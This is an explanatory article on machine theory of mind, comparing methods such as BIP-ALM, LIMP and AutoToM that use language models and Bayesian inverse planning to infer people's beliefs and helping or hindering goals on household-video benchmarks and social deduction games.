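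Bawatneh and colleagues asked models to list the relevant beliefs of everyone in 895 short stories. The best model scored 61.6% on a measure that combines the share of the beliefs it found with the share of its listed beliefs that were right. Models did worse when they had to assign facts to particular characters than when they only had to say what had happened. This is a serious weakness for judging help, because whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake depends on whether the speaker knows the truth.

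### What newer models still fail to see

Vision remains a problem even for the strongest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of which include an image. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). In 16% of the cases where a model failed a question, the mistake involved partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched together on a ring, and a carrot in someone's hand presents much the same difficulty.

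The mix of mistakes in these percentages is not typical of everyday use, because the researchers wrote the questions to make models fail and kept only those that at least one model had failed. An AI model assigned the causes of the mistakes, though a second one found almost the same share of visual errors.

The best models now make few such mistakes on a single try. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model would get all 16 tries right, four on each of four versions of a question, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%. Small error rates could also matter in a household video, which contains several actions, because missing one may reverse the answer. A model that recognises each action 97% of the time would get all eight actions in a video right only about 78% of the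 time.

Longer reasoning does little to fix this. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for consistent success rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Extra reasoning may therefore help a model infer that Jessica was lying, but it probably won't help much if the model failed to detect what was in the fridge.

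Models can also recognise the relevant visual evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, a study from January 2026, used control questions to check whether seven models could recognise a visual element needed for the answer. Six of them answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the control questions correctly, but scored 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points lower on the questions that depended on those elements. This resembles the 2024 result with the true list of actions. Questions about intent were not reliably harder than questions about physical movement in the same videos, so the models may have trouble using visual evidence in general.

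*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a smaller gap between the two causes. It classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for intuitive judgements about images. It attributed 53% to misreading what was visible, 41% to wrong inferences about what was not visible, and 5% to faulty logic once the model had the facts right. A model could make either of the first two errors when judging whether someone is helping, because it has to see what she did and infer what she knew and wanted.

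## Why do models built for a single agent fail when two interact?

A model that infers motives in a single step can rely on a convenient assumption, such as that anyone who answers a question is being helpful. Inverse planning makes this less likely because it requires working out how probable the behaviour would be under each possible motive. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined inverse planning with a language model in a method called BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models). The method did fairly well on scenes with one person but no better than guessing on scenes with two.

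### How BIP-ALM works

Jin and colleagues built BIP-ALM for their own test, MMToM-QA. The test has 134 simulated videos of a person looking for something in an apartment, with about 36 actions in each. Its 600 questions are split evenly between what the person wants and what the person believes. Each question has two options and comes with a video clip and a text describing the apartment and the person's actions. In one example, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table and keeps searching. The text mentions a cupcake in the microwave. She is more likely to want the cupcake than the glass, because she could have picked up the glass when she passed it.

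BIP-ALM answers such a question in four steps:

1. It turns the scene into symbols. A vision program maps the objects in each video frame, and GPT-4 translates the text into statements such as "In(cupcake, microwave)" and actions such as "walk towards kitchen". BIP-ALM merges the two and divides the scene into time steps, one for each action.
2. It turns each option into a hypothesis with two parts: an object the person wants and a belief about where that object is.
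3. It estimates what the person believed at each earlier time step. At the start, the object could be in any of the possible places with equal probability. If Emily then opens a cabinet and sees no cupcake, that cabinet drops off the list.
4. It scores the actions. A language model receives the state of the scene, the supposed goal and the list of places, and BIP-ALM reads off the probability that the model gives to what the person actually did.

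In the maze and food-truck studies, a planning program calculated these probabilities. That would be very slow in a furnished apartment, so the language model takes its place. To compare two hypotheses, BIP-ALM uses

$$\frac{P(g_1,b_1^t\mid s,a)}{P(g_2,b_2^t\mid s,a)}=\frac{\pi(a^t\mid g_1,b_1^t)\,P(b_1^t\mid \hat b^{t-1},s^t)}{\pi(a^t\mid g_2,b_2^t)\,P(b_2^t\mid \hat b^{t-1},s^t)}\prod_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\frac{\pi(a^\tau\mid g_1,\hat b^\tau)}{\pi(a^\tau\mid g_2,\hat b^\tau)}$$

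Here $g$ is the goal, $b^t$ the belief in the hypothesis, $\hat b$ the estimated belief at an earlier step, $s$ the state, $a$ the action and $\pi$ the language model's probability. The ratio is above one if the first hypothesis is better than the second at explaining the latest action, the earlier actions and what the person has seen.

For example, Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it again, and BIP-ALM has to judge whether she wants a plate or a salmon. When she opens the oven, BIP-ALM rates the plate as more likely. But someone who wanted a plate would have taken it, so once she closes the oven, the ratio is 1.32 in favour of the salmon, or a probability of about 57% if nothing else separates the two. The margin is small, but BIP-ALM only has to pick the more probable option.

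Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion), on 1,000 other simulated videos labelled with the person's goal, beliefs and actions. BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly with Llama 2 and 75.3% with GPT-J. People answered 93.0% correctly. GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time, got 44.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

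The difference was greatest on questions that depended most on a person's beliefs. When someone was about to look in the wrong place, GPT-4V identified the false belief 13% of the time, compared with 68% for BIP-ALM. When someone opened a container and closed it without taking anything, as Karen did, GPT-4V got the goal right 4% of the time and BIP-ALM 72%. GPT-4V seems to have treated the contents of an opened container as what the person wanted.

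### Why its scores differ between papers

Other papers report a much lower score for BIP-ALM on the same test. Zhang and colleagues report 56.2% in *AutoToM*, and Liao and colleagues repeat that figure. The score is lower because of a change in language model. To make their comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues ran the methods they compared on GPT-4o, which replaced BIP-ALM's fine-tuned Llama 2.

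| Language model inside BIP-ALM | Fine-tuned on household scenes | Score on MMToM-QA (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No | 65.3 | Jin and colleagues |
| GPT-J | Yes | 75.3 | Jin and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | No | 59.7 | Jin and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | Yes | 76.7 | Jin and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | No | 56.2 | Zhang and colleagues |

GPT-4o is far more capable than Llama 2, but here it scored about 20 points lower than the fine-tuned Llama 2. BIP-ALM's prompts consist of symbols that would rarely appear in a language model's other input, and a model apparently has to learn how people's actions follow from them. The 56.2% is therefore a reasonable score for BIP-ALM's structure with an off-the-shelf model, but it understates the performance of the method that Jin and colleagues designed.

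### No better than guessing on two-person scenes

Shi and colleagues ran the original version, with the fine-tuned Llama 2, on MuMA-ToM and report an overall score of 33.9%, about what guessing would give. It scored 41.2% on beliefs, 34.1% on social goals and 30.6% on beliefs about another's goal. Each type has the same number of questions, so the overall score should equal the average of these three scores, which is 35.3%. At least one of the published numbers is therefore probably wrong. Liao and colleagues give the overall score as 35.3% but label it as a GPT-4o result, even though their scores by type are the same as those for Llama 2.

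The discrepancy hardly matters, because guessing could easily produce either figure on 900 questions. The 41.2% on beliefs is harder to explain by guessing. One would also expect BIP-ALM to score highest on beliefs, because a belief about the physical world is the only one of the three unknowns it represents.

The question of why Sarah moved David's book from the desk to the coffee table shows how BIP-ALM fails. Each answer pairs a social goal with a belief about what David wants, but a hypothesis in BIP-ALM can include only something Sarah wants and her belief about where it is. Here, the hypothesis would be that she wants the book on the coffee table and believes it is on the desk, where she can see it, and this fits all three answers.

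As an invented example, suppose the language model assigns probability 0.7 to her picking up the book and 0.8 to her then putting it on the coffee table. The likelihood is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 under every answer. The last column shows the result the joint calculation for Sarah and David would give with equal priors.

| Sarah's social goal and belief about David | What BIP-ALM can represent | Likelihood | Posterior, BIP-ALM | Posterior, joint calculation |
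|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping; he wants it on the desk | She wants the book on the coffee table | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Hindering; he wants it on the coffee table | She wants the book on the coffee table | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Helping; he wants it on the coffee table | She wants the book on the coffee table | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

More evidence of the same kind would not break the tie. If Sarah crossed three rooms to reach the coffee table, BIP-ALM would assign a higher probability to her wanting the book there, but it would be no better at inferring why. It can't even rule out the two self-contradictory answers, because the contradiction is between two things the model leaves out.

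In practice, the three scores would rarely be exactly equal, because the program might translate the answers differently. For example, it might mistake David's supposed wish for Sarah's own goal. The first answer would then become "she wants the book on the desk", which her behaviour contradicts, but the other two would still tie.

### What a single-agent model leaves out

BIP-ALM can't represent goals that depend on another person's goal, so it can't distinguish Sarah wanting the book on the table from Sarah wanting David to have it where he likes. It also can't represent beliefs about another person's goal, so it can't represent Sarah trying to help David but being wrong about what he wants.

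To get round this by translating social goals into physical ones, a modeller would have to do the social reasoning by hand before the program started. If Kevin is looking for a magazine, for example, turning "hinder Kevin" into "keep the magazine away from Kevin" requires knowing what Kevin wants or, if the person hindering him may be mistaken, what that person *thinks* he wants.

Speech causes a further problem, and the two people talk in two thirds of the scenes. When Jessica falsely tells Kevin that the magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, nothing in the apartment moves. In a single-agent model, an action is worth taking only if it brings the physical world closer to what the agent wants. Adding "say" to the list of actions would not help, because a true answer, a lie and silence would all leave the magazine where it was. Jessica's lie makes sense only if she expects Kevin to believe it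 and search the wrong cabinet, so the model has to include Kevin's beliefs among the things she can change.

The same gap limits what BIP-ALM can infer about Kevin, because the model updates a person's beliefs only from what that person can see. If Kevin walks straight past several cupboards to the bedroom cabinet, the model could infer that he believes the magazine is there, but not that he believes it because Jessica told him.

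### Is that really why it scored so badly?

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to these missing variables, though they say BIP-ALM's symbols also limit it. The tie over Sarah's book shows that a single-agent model is bound to fail on some questions, but it doesn't establish why BIP-ALM scored only 33.9%, because the model had several other disadvantages.

BIP-ALM failed partly because it lacked information. The texts in MMToM-QA list what is in the apartment, but those in MuMA-ToM do not, and BIP-ALM can't fill in what the video doesn't show. On MMToM-QA, BIP-ALM with Llama 2 fell from 76.7% to 61.2% when it had only the video. Its training was also a handicap, because the fine-tuning, which had added 17 points to the Llama 2 version's score, used only scenes of one person searching for an object.

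The language model may also have been too weak. LIMP, which Shi and colleagues built for two-person scenes, includes social goals and beliefs about another person's goal. It scored 76.6% when GPT-4o estimated how likely each action and utterance was, but only 33.0% with Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of BIP-ALM's language model. The smaller model could not handle the concept of hindering. The social variables are therefore of little use without a language model that can predict how people behave when they want to help or hinder.

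The 43-point gap between BIP-ALM and LIMP is weak evidence about the variables themselves, because the methods also differ in their language models, training, how they describe a scene and how they handle missing information.

AutoToM, which selects the mental variables for each question, provides a better comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested a version restricted to a single-agent model, with the same language model and event records, and another version that could not revise its initial choice of variables.

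| Version of AutoToM | MMToM-QA (%) | MuMA-ToM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.0 | 81.4 |
| Single-agent model only | 82.7 | 50.8 |
| Initial choice of variables only | 79.0 | 77.9 |

Restricting the model to one agent made almost no difference on one-person scenes but lowered performance by 31 points on two-person scenes. An inability to revise its initial choice can't alone explain the drop, because the version with that limitation lost less than 4 points on the same scenes. This is good evidence that the missing variables matter a lot.

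But the single-agent version of AutoToM still scored 17 points more than BIP-ALM. Very roughly, then, the single-agent structure accounts for two thirds of the gap between BIP-ALM and the full AutoToM, and BIP-ALM's other disadvantages account for the other third. The structure's true share could be larger, because AutoToM describes goals in ordinary language. "To help David" can therefore be listed as a physical goal, and GPT-4o may then do some of the social reasoning that the single-agent model is meant to leave out.

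Nobody seems to have added only the social variables to BIP-ALM and kept everything else the same. Such an experiment could start from one small language model and fine-tune it on two-person scenes, using the 1,030 training videos that come with MuMA-ToM. Every version would receive correct lists of the objects, actions and remarks in each scene, so that vision played no part. The versions would differ only in their hypotheses, and the question about Sarah would separate them:

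- With physical goals only, the three answers should tie.
- With social goals but no beliefs about another's goal, the model would have to use David's real goal, as the 2009 maze model did. He wanted the book on the desk, so moving it would look like hindering, and the model would pick the wrong answer.
- With both, it should find the right answer.

If all three versions stayed near chance, the language model would be the more likely cause. Comparing scenes with and without conversation would then show how much of the remaining difficulty came from speech. The same versions should score about equally on MMToM-QA, where there is nobody to help or hinder.

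### A two-agent model has limits too

LIMP fixes the gaps that make BIP-ALM fail on Sarah's book, but its variables are also fixed, limited to the three unknowns that MuMA-ToM tests. Zhang and colleagues also tried both methods on BigToM, HiToM and ToMi, which has short stories like the one about Sally's marble. All scores are for GPT-4o except BIP-ALM's on MuMA-ToM, which matches the Llama 2 result.

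| Test | GPT-4o alone (%) | With BIP-ALM (%) | With LIMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 50.3 | 61.7 |
| ToMi | 77.0 | 55.6 | 44.6 |
| HiToM | 50.0 | 14.5 | 6.5 |

Both methods beat plain GPT-4o in the setting they were designed for, and LIMP also beat it on the older household test. On all the other tests they did worse than plain GPT-4o, sometimes much worse. LIMP scored 6.5% on HiToM, about what random guessing among the test's 15 locations would give.

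LIMP got only 5% of the easiest HiToM questions right, although these are only about where an object really is and GPT-4o answered 92.5% of them correctly without any help. LIMP looks for the hypothesis about a person's mind that best explains what that person did and said, so it has nothing to explain when the question is simply where the milk is. Nested beliefs may also matter on typical HiToM questions, such as where Alex thinks Sally thinks the milk is, because none of LIMP's three variables is a belief about a belief. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that LIMP does not infer such beliefs explicitly and goes no further than two levels.

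The restricted, single-agent version of AutoToM further weakens the nesting explanation. It scored 67.0% on HiToM, only 5.5 points below the full method, and on 200 questions a difference of that size could be chance. LIMP's low score is therefore better explained by forcing every question into one structure than by the lack of one particular variable. Even so, any fixed set of variables will fail on questions that depend on something outside it, as BIP-ALM's did on Sarah's book. LIMP's structure also kept GPT-4o from using abilities it already had.

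Both methods also depend on the form of the question because they take their hypotheses from the answer options. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers had tested them only on multiple-choice questions. An onlooker who sees Sarah pick up the book has to think of possible explanations on their own.

### Newer single-agent methods

Researchers have continued to improve single-agent models. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, kept BIP-ALM's equations but used language models with up to 405 billion parameters. Instead of fine-tuning the largest model, they fine-tuned a small one and transferred the effect:

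$$\bar\pi(a)\propto \pi_{\text{large}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(a)}$$

If fine-tuning doubles the small model's probability that someone will close the oven, the method also doubles the large model's probability, before rescaling. This method raised the score on MMToM-QA to 81.3%. It would not help with the question about Sarah, because even a better estimate of how likely she was to move the book would be the same under all three answers.

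Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, addressed a different weakness, which is that inverse planning is too slow for a robot that has to help someone in real time. They trained small language models to watch a person and list several possible goals with a probability for each. No one has to label the person's real goal. Training rewards the model according to how well its list explains what the person did:

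$$R=\sum_i q_i\log\big[P(a\mid m_i,s)\,P(m_i)\big]-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to hypothesis $m_i$. The last term rewards spreading probability over several hypotheses. Suppose there are two goals with equal priors, and the person's actions have likelihood 0.4 under one and 0.1 under the other. Putting all the probability on the better goal gives a reward of −1.61, and so does splitting it evenly. The best reward, −1.39, comes from assigning them 0.8 and 0.2, the same probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. After training, the model produces such an answer without working through the calculation.

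In simulated household tasks, a helper using the untrained Qwen3-4B model sped up the other agent's work by 2.3%, and MindZero training raised this to 19.1%. When 12 real people controlled the other agent, the speed-up was 19.7%. So a single-agent model of the person being helped seems to be enough for a helper to be useful, as long as that person just pursues the task. But training a model to recognise that somebody else is helping takes more than a single-agent planner. If such a planner supplied the likelihoods, a list that explained Sarah's move as kindness would earn the same reward as one that explained it as spite, so training could not teach the difference.

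Jin and colleagues (2024) list the narrow range of household scenes and the absence of emotions as limitations of their work, but not the absence of a second person. Zhang and colleagues say that MindZero does not model how several agents reason about one another, and they plan to include this in its training. Even a household helper would benefit from modeling this reasoning. People who know they have a helper may leave the plates for it to fetch, and a single-agent model could infer that they don't want any plates.

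## How can a language model's sense of likely behaviour reveal social goals?

Shi and colleagues built LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning) to infer people's motives in two-person scenes. It uses a language model to estimate how likely a person with a given motive would be to act or speak as this one did, rather than to name the motive directly. It repeats this for each possible motive and compares the results using Bayes' rule.

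### From a video to three hypotheses

LIMP first makes the kind of event record described earlier, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro lists the actions in the video and GPT-4o adds the text and fills the gaps. Shi and colleagues prompted Gemini to write "some object" when it couldn't identify what someone had picked up, because its guesses about small or hidden objects could easily be wrong. They judged the accuracy of the listed actions by how close each one was in meaning to the true action. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 86.6% once GPT-4o had filled the gaps.

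GPT-4o also infers where objects were at the start. If Alice takes a carrot from the fridge, for example, the carrot must have been there. This lets LIMP ignore most of the 300 or more objects in each apartment, but the inferred starting state depends on Gemini's description of who picked up what.

Next, GPT-4o turns each of the three possible answers into a hypothesis about one person's mind. Each hypothesis covers the person's belief about where things are, their social goal, and their belief about what the other person wants. In one example, Jessica tells Kevin that his magazine is in the bedroom cabinet when she knows it isn't. In all three hypotheses, she knows the magazine isn't there and believes Kevin wants it. The hypotheses differ only in whether she is helping him, hindering him or acting independently.

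LIMP expresses all of this in ordinary English, so unlike BIP-ALM it works with a language model straight off the shelf.

### Scoring what someone does and says

LIMP goes through the scene step by step and estimates how likely each of the person's actions and remarks would be under each hypothesis. If $E$ is everything that both people did and said, and $E_t$ is the part of it before step $t$, the formula is

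$$P(H \mid E, s_0) \propto P(H)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} L(a_t \mid E_t, s_0, H)\,L(u_t \mid E_t, s_0, H)$$

$H$ is the hypothesis, $P(H)$ is its prior, and the left side is its posterior. $a_t$ and $u_t$ are what the person in question does and says at step $t$. $T$ is the last step, and $s_0$ is the state of the apartment at the start. $L$ is the language model's estimate of how likely the action or remark is, and $\prod$ means that LIMP multiplies the estimates for all the steps. LIMP uses the other person's behaviour only as context and does not score it.

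Shi and colleagues illustrate one step with a person who has just put a potato in the fridge. Call her Nina, and suppose that Tom is looking for a potato. Nina walks towards the table and then tells him that she found a potato in the fridge. With invented figures and equal priors, the calculation looks like this:

| Nina's social goal | Likelihood of the walk | Posterior after the walk | Likelihood of the remark | Posterior after both |
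|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Hindering | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Acting independently | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Nina might walk to the table whatever her social goal, so the walk doesn't favour any of the hypotheses. Her remark separates them because she knows it is true, and someone trying to keep Tom from the potato would be unlikely to tell him where it is.

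If Nina thought the potato was in a cupboard, the same remark would be evidence against helping, so each hypothesis has to include a belief as well as a social goal.

### Is it easier to produce a lie than to spot one?

Shi and colleagues think LIMP works because language models find it much easier to make up a lie for someone with a given belief and social goal than to recognise when someone is lying to hinder another person. The models they tested in 2024 often mistook a false answer for help. But a model told to write dialogue for a woman who wants to stop a man finding his magazine can easily have her send him to the wrong room. LIMP is meant to use this ability to interpret people's behaviour.

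The main evidence comes from removing only the inverse planning from the method. The table shows the percentage of MuMA-ToM questions each version answered correctly.

| Method | Belief | Social goal | Belief about another's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with still frames and text | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| LIMP without inverse planning | | | | 55.3 |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
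| LIMP using Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8 | 23.4 | 37.7 | 33.0 |

Inverse planning added 21 points, far too many to be chance on 900 questions. The gain may not always be this large. GPT-4o later scored 63.6% by itself on event records made in a similar way, which would reduce the gain to 13 points. LIMP still got nearly a third of the questions about social goals wrong.

These results don't directly show that GPT-4o is better at producing lies than at spotting them. Shi and colleagues did not measure how well it lies, and LIMP uses it only to judge whether a remark is likely, given a motive. The gain might instead come from making GPT-4o evaluate each motive separately, so that it can't conclude "she answered him, so she was helping" before evaluating whether she was hindering. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to have GPT-4o write what a hinderer would say in each scene and check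 whether those lines are as good as its judgements.

Some evidence suggests a similar gap in other tasks. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports that models could regularly outperform people at generating text and images but did worse than people at choosing between candidates or answering questions about what they had generated. That work covers generation in general, but games with secret roles test deception more directly.

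In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 games of Werewolf, in which two secret werewolves try to get the other six players eliminated. The werewolves won 70 games, and players correctly judged whether a statement was deceptive only 52% of the time. These results don't firmly show that models lie better than they detect lies, because the measure of detection is poor. Judgements were scored against the speaker's own private label for each statement, and ordinary villagers labelled 71% of their statements deceptive, compared with 76% for werewolves. The paper's summary, however, gives the werewolves' rate as 31%.

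Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, separate the abilities more carefully. In their game, a villager has to decide whether to believe a detective, who knows which player is the mafioso, or the mafioso, who denies it. If $p$ is the probability that the mafioso wins, their model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d)$$

$m$ measures how well the mafioso deceives, $d$ how well the detective conveys the truth, and $v$ how strongly the villager responds to the difference between $m$ and $d$. At $v = 0$, the villager chooses between the two players with equal probability. When $d$ exceeds $m$ by 1, the mafioso wins 27% of the time if $v = 1$ and 12% if $v = 2$.

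Across 14,000 games, the ten models varied widely in how well they detected the mafioso. Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 50.6% of the time. In one game, a detective announced that she had investigated Bob and that he was the mafioso. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it was leaning towards believing her, then voted to arrest her. The formula can't show whether a model is better at deceiving than at detecting, because it measures the two on different scales. But the wide range in detection suggests that poor detection is a weakness of particular models more than of language models in general.

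Models may miss lies partly because they check whether a statement is factually correct instead of whether the speaker believes it. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested models on arguments whose honesty depended on what the writer believed. The language models called most of the arguments truthful, often because the facts were correct or the writer had expressed a personal opinion. LIMP makes this mistake less likely by including the speaker's beliefs in the model's input.

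The newest models are much better at finding liars. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, tested them on 25 games of Avalon, in which two of five players secretly try to sabotage the group. Each model had to name both saboteurs from among the other four players. Random guessing would succeed in about 4 games. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14. Training on other games raised the small model Qwen3-8B from 12 to 18.

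Twenty-five games are too few to rank these models, and language models wrote the dialogue in them. In 20 games between real people, the trained Qwen3-8B named both deceivers in only 7, up from 4 before training. Even so, the problem LIMP was designed to work around has probably shrunk considerably since 2024.

### Why a small model failed

LIMP relies on the language model to predict how a hinderer would behave. According to Shi and colleagues, LIMP did no better than guessing with Llama 3.1 8B because that model did not understand hindering.

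The score for social goals was even lower, at 23.4%, or about 70 of the 300 questions. About half of these questions involve someone who is helping, so the model must have got at least 80 of those wrong too. Poor estimates of how a hinderer would behave could explain these errors as well, because LIMP compares all three social goals for every question. If the model rates honest directions as likely behaviour for a hinderer, it can get a question wrong even when the person is plainly helping.

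### What LIMP approximates

LIMP gives the language model everything Jessica and Kevin have done and said so far and relies on it to infer what Jessica thinks Kevin believes, rather than calculating this explicitly. The input may include events Jessica did not see, such as Kevin moving the magazine while she was in another room, so the model also has to track what each person knows.

This takes a lot of computation for long scenes, because the model reprocesses the earlier events at each step. If one event happens per step, it processes 45 earlier events in total, counting repeats, for a 10-step scene and 4,950 for a 100-step scene.

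LIMP also stops at two levels of recursion, the state of the world and one person's view of the other's mind. If Jessica knows that Kevin distrusts her, she might tell him the truth about the magazine so that he looks somewhere else. To understand this, an observer has to consider what Jessica thinks Kevin thinks about *her*, which LIMP does not represent. GPT-4o might still recognise a double bluff from the earlier conversation, but nothing in the method ensures it.

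### When the event record is wrong

A single misperceived action can reverse LIMP's conclusion. This happened in a scene where Sarah told Michael that the wine was in a bathroom cabinet, and Gemini wrongly reported that he took it from there. The task is to choose the *least* likely explanation of her advice, assuming she knows what is in the cabinet. The correct choice is that she was trying to help.

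From Gemini's report, LIMP inferred that the wine had been there from the start and that Sarah knew it. This made her lie look like a true and useful remark, which a helper would be likely to make and a hinderer would not. LIMP therefore rated hindering as the least likely explanation, which was reasonable given the false report.

If Gemini reports an action that never happened, filling gaps from context can't correct the error and might make it worse. Had Gemini reported that Michael took "some object", GPT-4o would probably have filled in "wine", because he and Sarah had been talking about it. Shi and colleagues give a similar example in which someone only opens and closes a fridge, but Gemini also reports that they took something out.

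### Is a language model's estimate a model of planning?

Like BIP-ALM, LIMP replaces the planner of the maze and food-truck studies with a language model's estimates of what people are likely to do. Whether this is still inverse planning depends on how closely those estimates resemble the planner's.

They differ in one way that matters for Bayes' rule. OpenAI reveals only the five most probable next words or word pieces for GPT-4o, so Shi and colleagues couldn't read off the probability of a whole action or remark. Instead, they had GPT-4o answer "A) Likely" or "B) Unlikely" and used the probability of "A" as the likelihood. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) distinguishes the probability a model gives to a sentence from its answer to a question about that sentence, and concludes that the answer is not a substitute for the probability.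 LIMP uses the probability of an answer to such a question, rather than the probability of the action or remark itself.

Suppose Mary tells John that the beer is in the fridge. If she is helping and believes it is there, the probability that she says so might be 0.9. If she is hindering and knows it is on the coffee table, she could name any of about ten other places, so the probability that she picks the fridge might be 0.09. With equal priors, Bayes' rule favours helping by ten to one. But "the fridge" is also a plausible thing for a liar to say, so GPT-4o might answer "Likely" with probability 0.9 in both cases. LIMP would then rate helping and hindering as equally probable.

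This seldom matters on MuMA-ToM, where the question usually supplies enough facts to make only one answer sensible and LIMP only has to rank the answers correctly. It would matter more for a robot deciding how far to trust Mary. Liao and colleagues describe the estimates in the model their method builds on as "local surrogate scores", which is a more modest term.

The best evidence for using a language model comes from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), which adapted the food-truck study to three restaurants, any of which might be closed. In one version, a person passes an open Chinese restaurant, continues until he sees that the Japanese one is closed, and returns to the Chinese one without trying the Mexican one. The sensible conclusion is that he likes Japanese food best and Chinese next.

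When asked directly, GPT-4o gave this order of preference a probability of 1.2%. When it only estimated how likely each move was under each of 20 hypotheses, and a program applied Bayes' rule to those estimates, the probability rose to 48.4%. If the Japanese restaurant was open and he turned away anyway, the probability fell to 0.3%. Across ten different routes, the method's conclusions correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal planner.

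Smaller models also gained. All seven that Gelpí and colleagues tried, including Llama 3 8B, produced results that correlated with the ideal planner's, with correlations of at least 0.55. A small model can evidently estimate how a hungry person would walk, so LIMP's failure with a similar model probably had more to do with hindering than with planning in general. Gelpí and colleagues also rescaled the estimates for the possible moves to add up to one, which avoids the problem with Mary and the fridge. But their task had only one agent and a short list of possible moves.

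However, there is evidence that language models often ignore how efficient an action is. In one scenario from Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Alice walks four steps south. A silver trophy is three steps south of where she started, and a bronze one is five steps south. People and an explicit planner inferred that she wanted the bronze trophy, because she had walked past the silver one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the silver one. Across all the scenarios, the planner's inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4's.

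*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, LIRAS, that uses a language model to write a small program describing the situation, then runs a planner on it. On the original food-truck scenes, its judgments correlated with people's at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. When the language model had the same program but had to draw the conclusions itself, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19.

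The planner was also more reliable in a game with an unusual rule that let players reuse a key on several doors. In that game, LIRAS's judgments had a correlation of 0.75 with people's, compared with 0.52 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. But o3 did about as well as LIRAS in most of the other key-and-door games, including one in which two players cooperated.

Neither study with a planner settles the question about LIMP, because both compared a planner and Bayes' rule with a language model that answered directly. That replaces both the planner and Bayes' rule, whereas LIMP replaces only the planner. A fairer test would compare a planner's likelihoods with a language model's, using the same scenes, hypotheses and event records. Ullman and colleagues' mazes would suit this well, because they already have a planner for helping and hindering, and a researcher could move a wall to see whether the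 language model's estimates change as they should.

For now, a language model's estimates seem to be a good substitute for a planner when the behaviour is familiar, but less reliable when the answer depends on exact distances or strange rules. However, the LIRAS paper says its planner can't yet deal adequately with competition between agents. To model Jessica's lie, a planner would have to predict how Kevin will interpret what she says. GPT-4o can estimate how likely the lie is without such a planner.

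## How can a method choose which minds and which evidence to consider?

BIP-ALM and LIMP both work from a fixed list of mental variables, and both did badly on questions that needed other variables. Putting every possible variable into every model isn't practical. Zhang and colleagues count 30 ways to model one person at a single moment, depending on whether the model includes a goal, a belief, an observation, another person's mind and so on. For three moments, that makes 27,000 combinations. Their method, AutoToM, starts with a very simple model and adds to it only while the answer remains uncertain.

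### Adding variables until the answer is clear

AutoToM first has a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, list what happened and in what order. GPT-4o then picks the fewest mental variables that could answer the question, and AutoToM looks only at the latest moment. For each hidden variable, GPT-4o suggests a few possible values, such as two things the person might believe. It also estimates how probable each step would be, for example how likely someone with a certain belief and goal is to act this way. AutoToM combines these estimates using Bayes' rule and gives the model a score:

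$$U = -H - 0.02\,n, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

$p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, and $n$ is the number of mental variables. $H$ is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer is certain, 0.693 when two are equally probable, and 1.099 when three are. The second term steers AutoToM toward simple models, which take less computation.

AutoToM accepts the answer if the score is at least −0.693. Otherwise, it tries adding each missing variable and keeps the one that raises the score most. When adding variables no longer helps, it adds the previous moment and repeats the process.

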